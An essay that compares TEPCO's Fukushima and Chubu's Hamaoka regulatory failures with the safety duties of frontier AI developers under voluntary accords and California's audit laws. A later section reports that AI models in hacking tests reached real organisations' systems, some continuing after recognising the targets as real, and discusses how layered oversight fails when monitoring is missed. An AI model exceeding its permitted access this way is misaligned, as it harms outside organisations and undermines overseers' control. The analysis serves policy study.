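After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator ordered nuclear plant operators to prepare for the loss of large parts of a plant to explosion or fire. Section B.5.b of the order, issued in February 2002, required them to have equipment and staff ready, and to be able to restore cooling to the reactor core and the spent fuel pool. An aircraft crash and a tsunami do similar damage to a plant, since both can wreck power supplies and pumps over a wide area at once.

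The Diet commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. Nils Diaz, a former chairman of the American regulator, said in October 2011 that the measures would have mitigated the accident.

NISA could not pass on the text of the section, because the Americans kept it secret. NISA officials visited the regulator in 2006 and 2008 and later asked for the text, but did not get it. One official recalled being offered a briefing on condition that nobody took notes or recorded it. NISA did receive the material shown at the 2006 meeting, and it treated the subject as one of aircraft and terrorism. The agency was short of staff, and officials thought the risk of an attack was lower in Japan. The head of the division responsible for accident management said he had never thought of bringing in equipment from outside a site. He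 understood its value during the first two days of the Fukushima accident.

From at least March 2009, TEPCO did not need to wait for NISA. That month the American regulator published similar requirements as an ordinary safety rule that anyone could read, although the detailed guidance stayed secret until May 2011. An operator that took its prime responsibility for safety seriously would have looked for such rules abroad. But American plants already met the requirements because their regulator had ordered them to, rather than relying on each company to think of them.

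### Regulation a week too late

NISA and JNES began to study compulsory severe accident measures in December 2009. Their report of April 2010 discussed how strict the rules should be and whether to apply them to existing plants. NISA then exchanged opinions with FEPC, and according to the Diet commission, the operators pressed for delay through FEPC.

The lobbying probably made less difference than the commission implies. NISA had planned to begin public discussion of the rules on 18 March 2011, a week after the tsunami, and to settle the technical details in summer 2012, so the rules would not have changed any plant before the tsunami. Most of the delay came between 1992 and 2009, when the regulators were content with voluntary measures.

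Regulators had their own reasons to keep quiet about risk. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA at the time of the accident, told the Investigation Committee how hard it was to talk to communities about the remaining risk once officials had reassured them. In 2006 the NSC considered adopting the IAEA's zones for evacuating residents before a release of radiation. According to an NSC member, the then head of NISA objected, saying "Don't wake a sleeping child". NISA would have given little encouragement to an operator that wanted to do more.

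### What the 2012 law changed

The Diet commission recommended a regulator independent of operators, politicians and the ministries that promoted nuclear power. It also called for rules for upgrading old reactors and criteria for closing them. In June 2012 the Diet passed a law that replaced NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside METI. The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013.

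| Subject | Before the accident | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents | Operators chose their own measures | The NRA requires measures, including backup power and pumps |
| Existing plants | Backcheck, with no duty to rebuild | Backfit: old plants must meet new standards |
| Age | No fixed limit | 40 years, with one extension of up to 20 |
| Operator's own safety review | Every ten years, with no duty to submit the results | After each periodic inspection, with results submitted and published |

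The regular safety evaluations are meant to make operators keep looking for improvements after passing the NRA's review. An operator does not need the NRA's approval for its evaluation, so its quality depends largely on the company.

In 2023 politicians loosened the age limit by changing the law to let operators exclude time that a reactor spent shut for regulatory reasons. In October 2024 the NRA approved continued operation of the oldest reactor, at Takahama, which was about to reach 50 years, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

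The industry also reorganised itself. The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) replaced an earlier industry body in November 2012. It sends teams to review members' plants, following the American model that Meserve had described to the Diet commission. The Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), founded in 2018, works out common technical measures and represents the industry in discussions with the NRA. FEPC used to do part of this work, but the NRA holds such discussions in public. Neither JANSI nor ATENA can order a reactor to shut down. In 2013 TEPCO set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, which reports to its board, to challenge the nuclear division from inside the company.

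The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, tried to stop people from treating the new standards as a ceiling. In July 2014, after the NRA found that two reactors at Sendai, in southern Japan, met the standards, he told reporters that the authority had judged whether the plant complied with them, and that he would not say it was safe. But the government was promising to restart any reactors the NRA passed and described the standards as the strictest in the world. Such statements encourage operators to treat the NRA's approval as sufficient.

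### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The first serious test of whether TEPCO had changed came at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the Japan Sea coast. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. The NRA also found that TEPCO had left broken intrusion detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA banned the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban lasted until December 2023.

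These were security failures, so they are not a fair test of TEPCO's engineering or its safety office. But the company had promised in 2013 to put safety first, and it still failed to meet basic requirements. The NRA responded much more firmly than NISA had. NISA let TEPCO postpone its backcheck by more than six years while the reactors ran, whereas the NRA kept the plant shut for 32 months until it was satisfied.

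Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident. A construction delay will put off the start of Unit 7 by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). The NRA requires a separate facility, with its own control room, power and pumps, so that staff can still cool a reactor after a terrorist attack, much the same danger that B.5.b addresses. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO said it was revising the facility's construction schedule because part of the concrete had come out uneven, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

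In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because it had missed the deadline for the same kind of facility, whereas missing the backcheck deadline had not forced any shutdown.

### Hamaoka

Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, owns one nuclear plant, Hamaoka, which stands above the expected source of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough. The plant has been shut since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to stop it. Chubu applied in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. The main question was the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand.

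The NRA broadly approved Chubu's figure in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). In February 2025, a whistleblower told the NRA that the company had supplied fabricated data for years. Chubu admitted this in December 2025, and the NRA halted the review.

Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports that Chubu Electric picked convenient earthquake data while appearing to use a proper method. Suppose, for example, that engineers promise to simulate 20 possible earthquakes and design for the one nearest the average. If individual results vary by about 20 per cent, the average of a batch of 20 varies by about 4.5 per cent (20 ÷ √20). If the engineers secretly run 50 batches and submit the one with the lowest average, that average will be about 10 per cent below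 the true one. A reviewer who sees only that batch will find that the engineers followed every step.

Outside investigators concluded in a September 2026 report to Chubu that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Xinhua reported that the investigators confirmed misconduct in 208 of 225 suspect evaluations and lacked the records to judge the other 17.

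The investigators did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the application team for its slow progress, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The company also relied on its "own sense of justice" to dismiss criticism that got in the way of this target, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*. After the NRA began interviewing staff in May 2025, Chubu tried to hide the evidence, partly by overwriting data.

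The consequences have been heavy by Japanese standards. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew both applications. In November METI ordered it to reform its operations, and the company penalised 13 people, asking two to resign, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media reports based on unnamed sources, said the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories. The NRA was expected to impose its own penalty before the end of the year.

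Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, called safety the "first and foremost responsibility" of operators, as quoted by AP (2026), and described the fabrication as a serious challenge to regulation. Both points are fair, but the NRA had accepted the figure, and a whistleblower exposed the problem. In a hearing on 24 November, the opposition legislator Kotaro Tatsumi asked the NRA to check operators' results with its own analyses. The NRA declined, according to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper. Such checks are feasible, since even NISA had JNES calculate the risks at Tomari 3 separately in 2008 and compare the results with Hokkaido Electric's.

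On 27 October the Shizuoka District Court dismissed a suit by 31 residents who wanted to keep Hamaoka shut, without ruling on whether the plant was safe. The court held that Chubu had in effect obtained the NRA's assessment by deception. But it reasoned that the reactors now had almost no prospect of passing a review, so there was nothing left to decide, according to Jiji Press.

### An enforced minimum beneath the operator's duty

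Before 2011, reactors kept running while their operators finished safety reviews, so TEPCO saved money by being slow. Since 2013, reactors have had to stay shut until they pass, so Chubu lost money with every year of delay and had a motive to falsify its data. The new arrangement is much safer for people living nearby. Chubu's falsified data never put a running reactor at risk, because Hamaoka was shut throughout, while three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running on the day of the tsunami with the backcheck unfinished. But the new arrangement also makes submitting honest data more expensive for operators, so the regulator has more reason to check the data independently.

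A compulsory minimum can also make it easier for operators to act when they already want to improve safety. When every operator must install backup pumps by the same deadline, installing them no longer looks like the admission of danger that TEPCO feared. Under the voluntary policy, a company that spent more than its rivals bore the whole cost and also drew suspicion that its plants were unsafe.

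This is a reason to add an enforced minimum to the operator's prime responsibility, not to replace that responsibility with rules. The NRA cannot require protection against a danger that only the operator has noticed. If a company today made a discovery like TEPCO's in 2008, it would have a legal duty to take account of it, and the NRA could order work on an existing plant. But the NRA would first have to hear about the discovery, and Chubu's managers ignored two internal warnings before someone went to the regulator.

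## What the case implies for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a position similar to TEPCO's in 2008. They know more about their systems than any government does, and few rules cover what they should do about a danger they discover themselves.

The inquiries and courts that examined TEPCO did not consider AI, so applying the case to AI developers is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the facts match. In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI also drew on a nuclear comparison when they suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their comparison concerned international inspection, whereas TEPCO's record concerns the duty of the company operating the plant.

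### Who is responsible for an AI system's safety

Governments and companies have agreed for several years, at least on paper, that developers are responsible for safety. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and sharing AI technology. Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, treated their responsibility for safe products as equal to their responsibility to innovate. But Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact plan for holding them to the commitments. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, in England. They affirmed that developers of the most capable models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but created no legal duties.

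Legislators have set some minimum requirements for AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, to assess and reduce that risk itself. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how providers can do so. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, the same year. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

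The plainest statement dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company is to have four layers of control:

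1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The sentence about responsibility is very close to the IAEA's Principle 1. But the IAEA's next principle requires an independent regulator with legal authority, and the accord has nothing equivalent. The document has no legal weight, and the administration still holds that AI companies are responsible for policing themselves (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The accord mostly replaces regulation with company responsibility, whereas nuclear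 safety requires both, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to write the four steps into law later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the accord that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AI companies should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. That is liability for harm already done, whereas prime responsibility for safety applies before any harm occurs.

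The British government tried to avoid taking over developers' responsibility for safety when it began testing their models. It founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 and said that the institute was not a regulator and that its tests were not meant to designate any system as safe. A developer whose model does well in those tests has learned something about the dangers the institute looked for, but still has to assess other dangers itself.

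### Standards written with the firms

A committee with many members from power companies developed the tsunami method that TEPCO relied on, and NISA adopted the method without checking it. AI developers now play a similar role in writing several standards.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to draw up safety standards and best practices. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies will have to fill that gap. The JSCE committee filled Japan's gap on tsunamis in much the same way.

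The federal government has a voluntary process of its own. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), led to a framework for vetting the most advanced models. Officials can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before its release, according to Newsday (2026). Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that officials discussed the testing rules with AI companies in early August but had not published them. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

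The JSCE published its method, so anyone could compare its tsunami sources with the long-term evaluation and notice that the method had none on the trench off Fukushima. Outsiders cannot look for a similar omission in an AI developer's rules if they have not seen them.

California has written a role for AI companies into law. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for approving private bodies, called independent verification organisations, that assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

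Legislators had considered a stronger version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft under which a new state commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Publishing both would have made it harder for a company to present the minimum as all that safety required. An amendment of 24 August removed both sets and the commission, and BSA, a software industry trade association, welcomed the change in a letter. Part of the industry therefore preferred that the state not write a minimum, much as FEPC had preferred voluntary measures against severe accidents. The letter does not show that BSA brought the change about.

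Some evidence also counts against a close parallel with Japan. OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion law, AB 1405, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). FEPC lobbied against compulsory rules when Japan's regulators moved towards them. California's agency also has to publish its criteria, review them regularly and report to the legislature on the working groups' findings, whereas NISA did nothing comparable with the JSCE method.

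It is reasonable for developers' engineers to sit on the groups that write AI standards, since a standard written without them would probably miss things that only they know. Competitors may also challenge one another's self-serving arguments, though Japan's power companies agreed to resist backfits. AI firms' involvement is well documented, but most of the standards do not exist yet, so nobody can tell whether the firms will weaken them.

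### Compliance as a defence in court

The JSCE method helped TEPCO's executives only indirectly in the Japanese courts. California's legislators considered much stronger protection for AI developers, but it shrank through successive amendments, which are listed in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

| Version of SB 813 | What the developer needed | Effect if someone sued over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate for the model from a private body that the state had approved | An affirmative defence: the certificate defeated the claim |
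| May 2025 | The same certificate | A rebuttable presumption: the court would assume reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit carried out to a standard identified under the law | Evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version would have turned a minimum into a ceiling directly. If a certified developer later found a serious danger that the certifying body had not tested for, fixing it would have cost money and brought no legal benefit, because the certificate already defeated claims for injury and property damage. Under the second version, a claimant might have overcome the presumption by proving that the company knew of the danger, but would first have had to find the evidence inside the company.

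Under the enacted law, an audit carries about as much weight as the JSCE method did in Tokyo. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could therefore repeat the circular reasoning of the TEPCO cases, because the companies help identify the standard, but the law leaves judges free to look beyond the audit.

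The EU's code of practice is similar. Independent experts drafted it, and model providers attended workshops with them. Signing it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The accord may even increase a company's legal exposure. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the companies made their promises publicly, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish those that break them. It also explains how audits could help courts distinguish negligence from a true accident or a blind spot in existing best practices.

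The TEPCO case does not fit neatly into either of those groups. The JSCE method had a blind spot, which would excuse a company that did not know about it. But TEPCO had calculated what the method might be missing and relied on it anyway. To catch this, a court would need to ask whether a company followed best practice and also what it knew that the auditor did not.

An audit can also harm the company that pays for it. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must list remedies for the deficiencies it identified, and a claimant could use any that remain unrepaired against the developer. Mondaq advises investors to follow up unresolved deficiencies. Because audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad report can decide not to have one. TEPCO's fear of admitting a gap was a similar deterrent, which is strongest for the developers with the most deficiencies to find.

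### A passed test as clearance

A month before the tsunami, NISA allowed Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years. The decision was sound evidence about how the reactor's components had aged but no evidence about flooding, and the company and the public could have taken it to mean that the reactor was safe.

California's legislators anticipated this mistake. The state must publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, and under AB 1405 each audit report must describe the audit's limitations. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and no one who was materially responsible for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months may take part in the audit.

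The scope of the audits is a greater concern. In an earlier draft of SB 813, a covered audit would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the enacted law, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore find that every control exists and operates as described without reaching a conclusion about whether the model is dangerous. NISA's inspections of the ten-yearly reviews after 2003 had the same weakness. The verification organisations are supposed to have expertise in the risks themselves, which may partly compensate, but the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

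The accord's auditors also check whether a company's controls work as intended. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that confidence depends on the layers failing independently of one another.

Suppose an AI developer has four layers of oversight (its monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee) and each would miss one serious problem in ten. If their failures were independent, all four would miss only one problem in 10,000. But if the monitoring fails to record one problem in 50, the other three layers miss it too, because they work from those records. All four then miss at least one problem in 50, which is 200 times as many. These figures are invented, but the NRA likewise relied on data from the company it was regulating when it reviewed Chubu's earthquake data. An auditor that can run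 its own tests on a model and read the raw records is far more useful than one that only reads a report.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests meant to be harmless. An outside evaluator, Irregular, had provided the test environments. It builds simulated computer networks where a model attempts hacking exercises, so that a developer can measure the danger before releasing the model. Some of those networks were connected to the internet when they were not supposed to be.

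On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic suspended all such tests on 23 July, had identified the three cases by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

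Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular said it had told its clients Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a single underlying issue in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google was the last of the four to make its case public, in September. Anthropic meanwhile extended its review to about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner.

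The firms explained the failures differently. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Help Net Security reported that Anthropic took responsibility but said many factors had contributed. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told reporters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's and involved no escape from a secure environment.

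Meta may be entirely right about the cause, but under the nuclear principle a contractor's mistake does not relieve the operator of responsibility. Meta chose the evaluator, supplied the model and could have insisted on proof that the network was closed. Anthropic's account is closer to the principle, because a misunderstanding involves both parties and the company did not leave responsibility with its contractor. But Anthropic made this statement after the fact, when taking responsibility is easier than checking every test beforehand would have been.

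Only one barrier separated the models from the outside world in these tests, and when it was missing, little else stopped them. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model stopped on its own after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. In four other runs, the model continued after meeting evidence that the system was real, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings by the partisan outlet Blaze Media. Fukushima Daiichi also depended on one barrier, the height of the ground, with no second barrier behind it.

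One supplier's mistake also affected four developers at once. If every large developer hires the same evaluator, outside testing gives much less independent assurance than the number of companies using it suggests. The American nuclear industry also shares an evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but a federal regulator inspects the same plants.

Irregular was slow to describe the full extent of the problem. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. A week later it published a post-mortem that did not give the total number of real-world attacks, according to Blaze Media. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of "marketing spin".

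Unlike in TEPCO's case, no public evidence shows that any of the four developers knew before July that the networks were open. Their failure therefore resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where the company did not know its training rules were too weak. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's incident better than TEPCO responded to the flood at Blayais, because it searched its own records for the same kind of failure and encouraged other developers to do so. Any developer that uses outside test environments has now had a clear warning and would have a much weaker excuse for a similar failure.

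Anthropic's numbers also show why a clean test is weak evidence about rare failures. According to Blaze Media, it reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had reached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. The chance of seeing at least one such run in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ*

A test of 1,000 attempts has about a 4 per cent chance of showing a failure, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 70,000 attempts. These figures are rough because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so the attempts were not really independent. But a developer may run a model millions of times after release, and a failure too rare to appear in a test can then happen repeatedly.

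### Differences between a reactor and an AI model

The comparison with TEPCO is weaker in four respects, and they do not all help the developers.

TEPCO held a licence, but most AI developers do not need one. California's SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI system there. Developers without a licence are still responsible for safety, since the IAEA applied Principle 1 even to operators without an authorisation. The lack of a licence mostly affects enforcement. The NRA could keep Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shut until TEPCO had repaired its security, but SB 813 gives California no such power over an AI model.

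Methods for estimating the hazard are also less mature for AI. TEPCO's engineers had a simulation they could check against historical tsunamis, and it estimated the height of the water in metres. An AI developer may learn that a model can complete a hacking exercise or answer certain questions about dangerous biology, but no accepted formula converts such a result into a yearly probability of disaster. A developer can therefore claim more plausibly than TEPCO could that an alarming result proves little.

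TEPCO made the same argument, but its own work shows a way to answer it. The trainee's 2006 flooding study simply assumed a water level and traced the damage. A developer can likewise suppose that a test environment is connected to the internet, or that someone has stolen the model, and work out what would follow. The internet exercise would have been useful to four companies in early 2026.

A developer can also lose control of its product much sooner. The best argument for giving the operator prime responsibility was that it controlled the plant. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has similar control, and can restrict the model or switch it off. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run or change it, and the developer cannot take it back. Almost everything the developer can do for safety comes before release. The federal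 government nevertheless told developers that its voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models, according to Pardesi and Dey.

Finally, developers know more, relative to outsiders, than TEPCO did. The warning about the trench off Fukushima came from a government body. AI developers build the systems, hold the records of how they behave, and decide how much access outsiders get. A warning about a new danger is therefore more likely to arise inside the company, where nobody else will see it unless the company reports it. This strengthens the case for giving developers prime responsibility, but it also makes it less likely that anyone would notice if they neglected it.

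### Is there a minimum to mistake for a ceiling?

Some would say that TEPCO's mistake is the wrong one to worry about in AI. A company can only treat a minimum as a ceiling if a minimum exists, and AI has very few. The accord, the federal testing process and California's audits are all voluntary. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors begins only in 2029. On this view, AI needs binding minimums, and worrying about ceilings is premature or even harmful, because it helps opponents of regulation argue that rules make companies complacent.

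Both industry and government have called for minimum rules. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the California laws. In 2024 he had vetoed a broader bill because it would have set strict standards by model size, without enough regard to where people used the model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

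Japan's experience with voluntary severe accident measures supports much of this argument. But Japan also had no official rule for estimating tsunami heights, and companies still came to treat the JSCE method as a ceiling. The lack of a rule can lead to a false ceiling because companies that need a standard will supply one when the government does not.

AI companies could reach the second stage quickly. They could come to judge whether they have done enough by the safety frameworks SB 53 requires them to publish, or by the best practices they agree on under the accord. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how their frameworks incorporate industry-consensus best practices. That requirement is reasonable, but industry consensus was also one of TEPCO's reasons for waiting.

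Supporters of self-regulation warn of the opposite danger, that official rules will go out of date. The Cato Institute argues that rules made in advance tend to be too prescriptive, and prefers audits by firms that the developers choose. TEPCO's permit, with its design height from 1960, shows that rules can go out of date. But nothing required the government to revisit that figure, which is a reason to write regular review into rules rather than do without them. California requires regular review of its audit criteria. Days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to consider going further, with evaluators stationed inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for models. Mondaq concluded that the present framework "may be a floor, not a ceiling".

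The best answer to the missing-floor argument is that AI needs an enforced minimum standard that is hard to use as proof of safety. To help with this, the state can publish what a test did not cover, and courts can give compliance less weight when a company knew more than its auditor. Neither step would delay setting the standard.

### What prime responsibility would ask of a developer

No AI law requires of developers exactly what the nuclear principle requires of operators. A developer that applied the principle to itself would have to do three things that TEPCO did partly or not at all.

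A developer would make its own estimates of the dangers its models might pose, even where no law requires it and no outside evaluator asks for it. It would use outside experts, as TEPCO used the JSCE, but would not treat their silence on a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. It would also look for combinations of failures, such as an open network combined with a model that keeps going after signs that its target is real. People who understand the consequences need to see the estimates. A team that measures a model's hacking ability and a team that protects the company's test networks could know as little of each other's work as TEPCO's tsunami specialists and plant designers did.

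**Developers should act on results that are worse than the rules assume.** Suppose a model passes every test that the government and the company's own framework require, but an internal team finds that it can do something dangerous that none of the tests measured. Under the principle, the developer should weigh the result at once and take reasonable precautions while it finds out more. It would not have to abandon the model because of one unconfirmed result, but it could restrict who can use the model, remove its access to some tools, or monitor it more closely.

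The Tokyo court that ruled for the shareholders in 2022 faulted Muto for ordering no protection while the JSCE studied the question. A developer could avoid this mistake by deciding on temporary measures the day it orders further study and setting a date for the study to end.

The hard cases arise when even the temporary measures are expensive, for example when the only effective one is to delay a release while competitors go ahead. Optimisation allows a company to weigh that cost, but it also requires the company to consider the danger, which TEPCO's risk lists left out.

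NISA could hardly have pressed TEPCO to act on the 15.7 m estimate before the company disclosed it. An AI developer applying this lesson would promptly give a result like that to the government and to its outside evaluator, even if it disagreed with the result or thought it uncertain. SB 53 requires companies to report specified critical safety incidents, but a rule limited to incidents would not have revealed TEPCO's calculation. Newsom's order asked officials to consider extending the reports to events in which a developer loses control of a model, which would still leave out most alarming test results.

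Publishing everything would be a mistake, because details of how a model helps with an attack could help an attacker. Too much secrecy also does harm, as when NISA never obtained the American security order. SB 813 offers a workable compromise by letting verification organisations remove details from their annual reports for security reasons, provided they describe what they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could similarly give officials its full hazard estimates and publish a summary.

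Companies will resist disclosure, as TEPCO did, because admitting a safety gap can harm them more than repairing it. A developer that announces an alarming result may face a delayed release, a lawsuit or an investigation, while a rival that did not look for problems has nothing to announce. If every developer reported worrying results each quarter, such reports would be routine and would do less harm to the companies making them. Until a law requires these reports, the developers that signed the accord could adopt them as one of the best practices they have agreed to write together.
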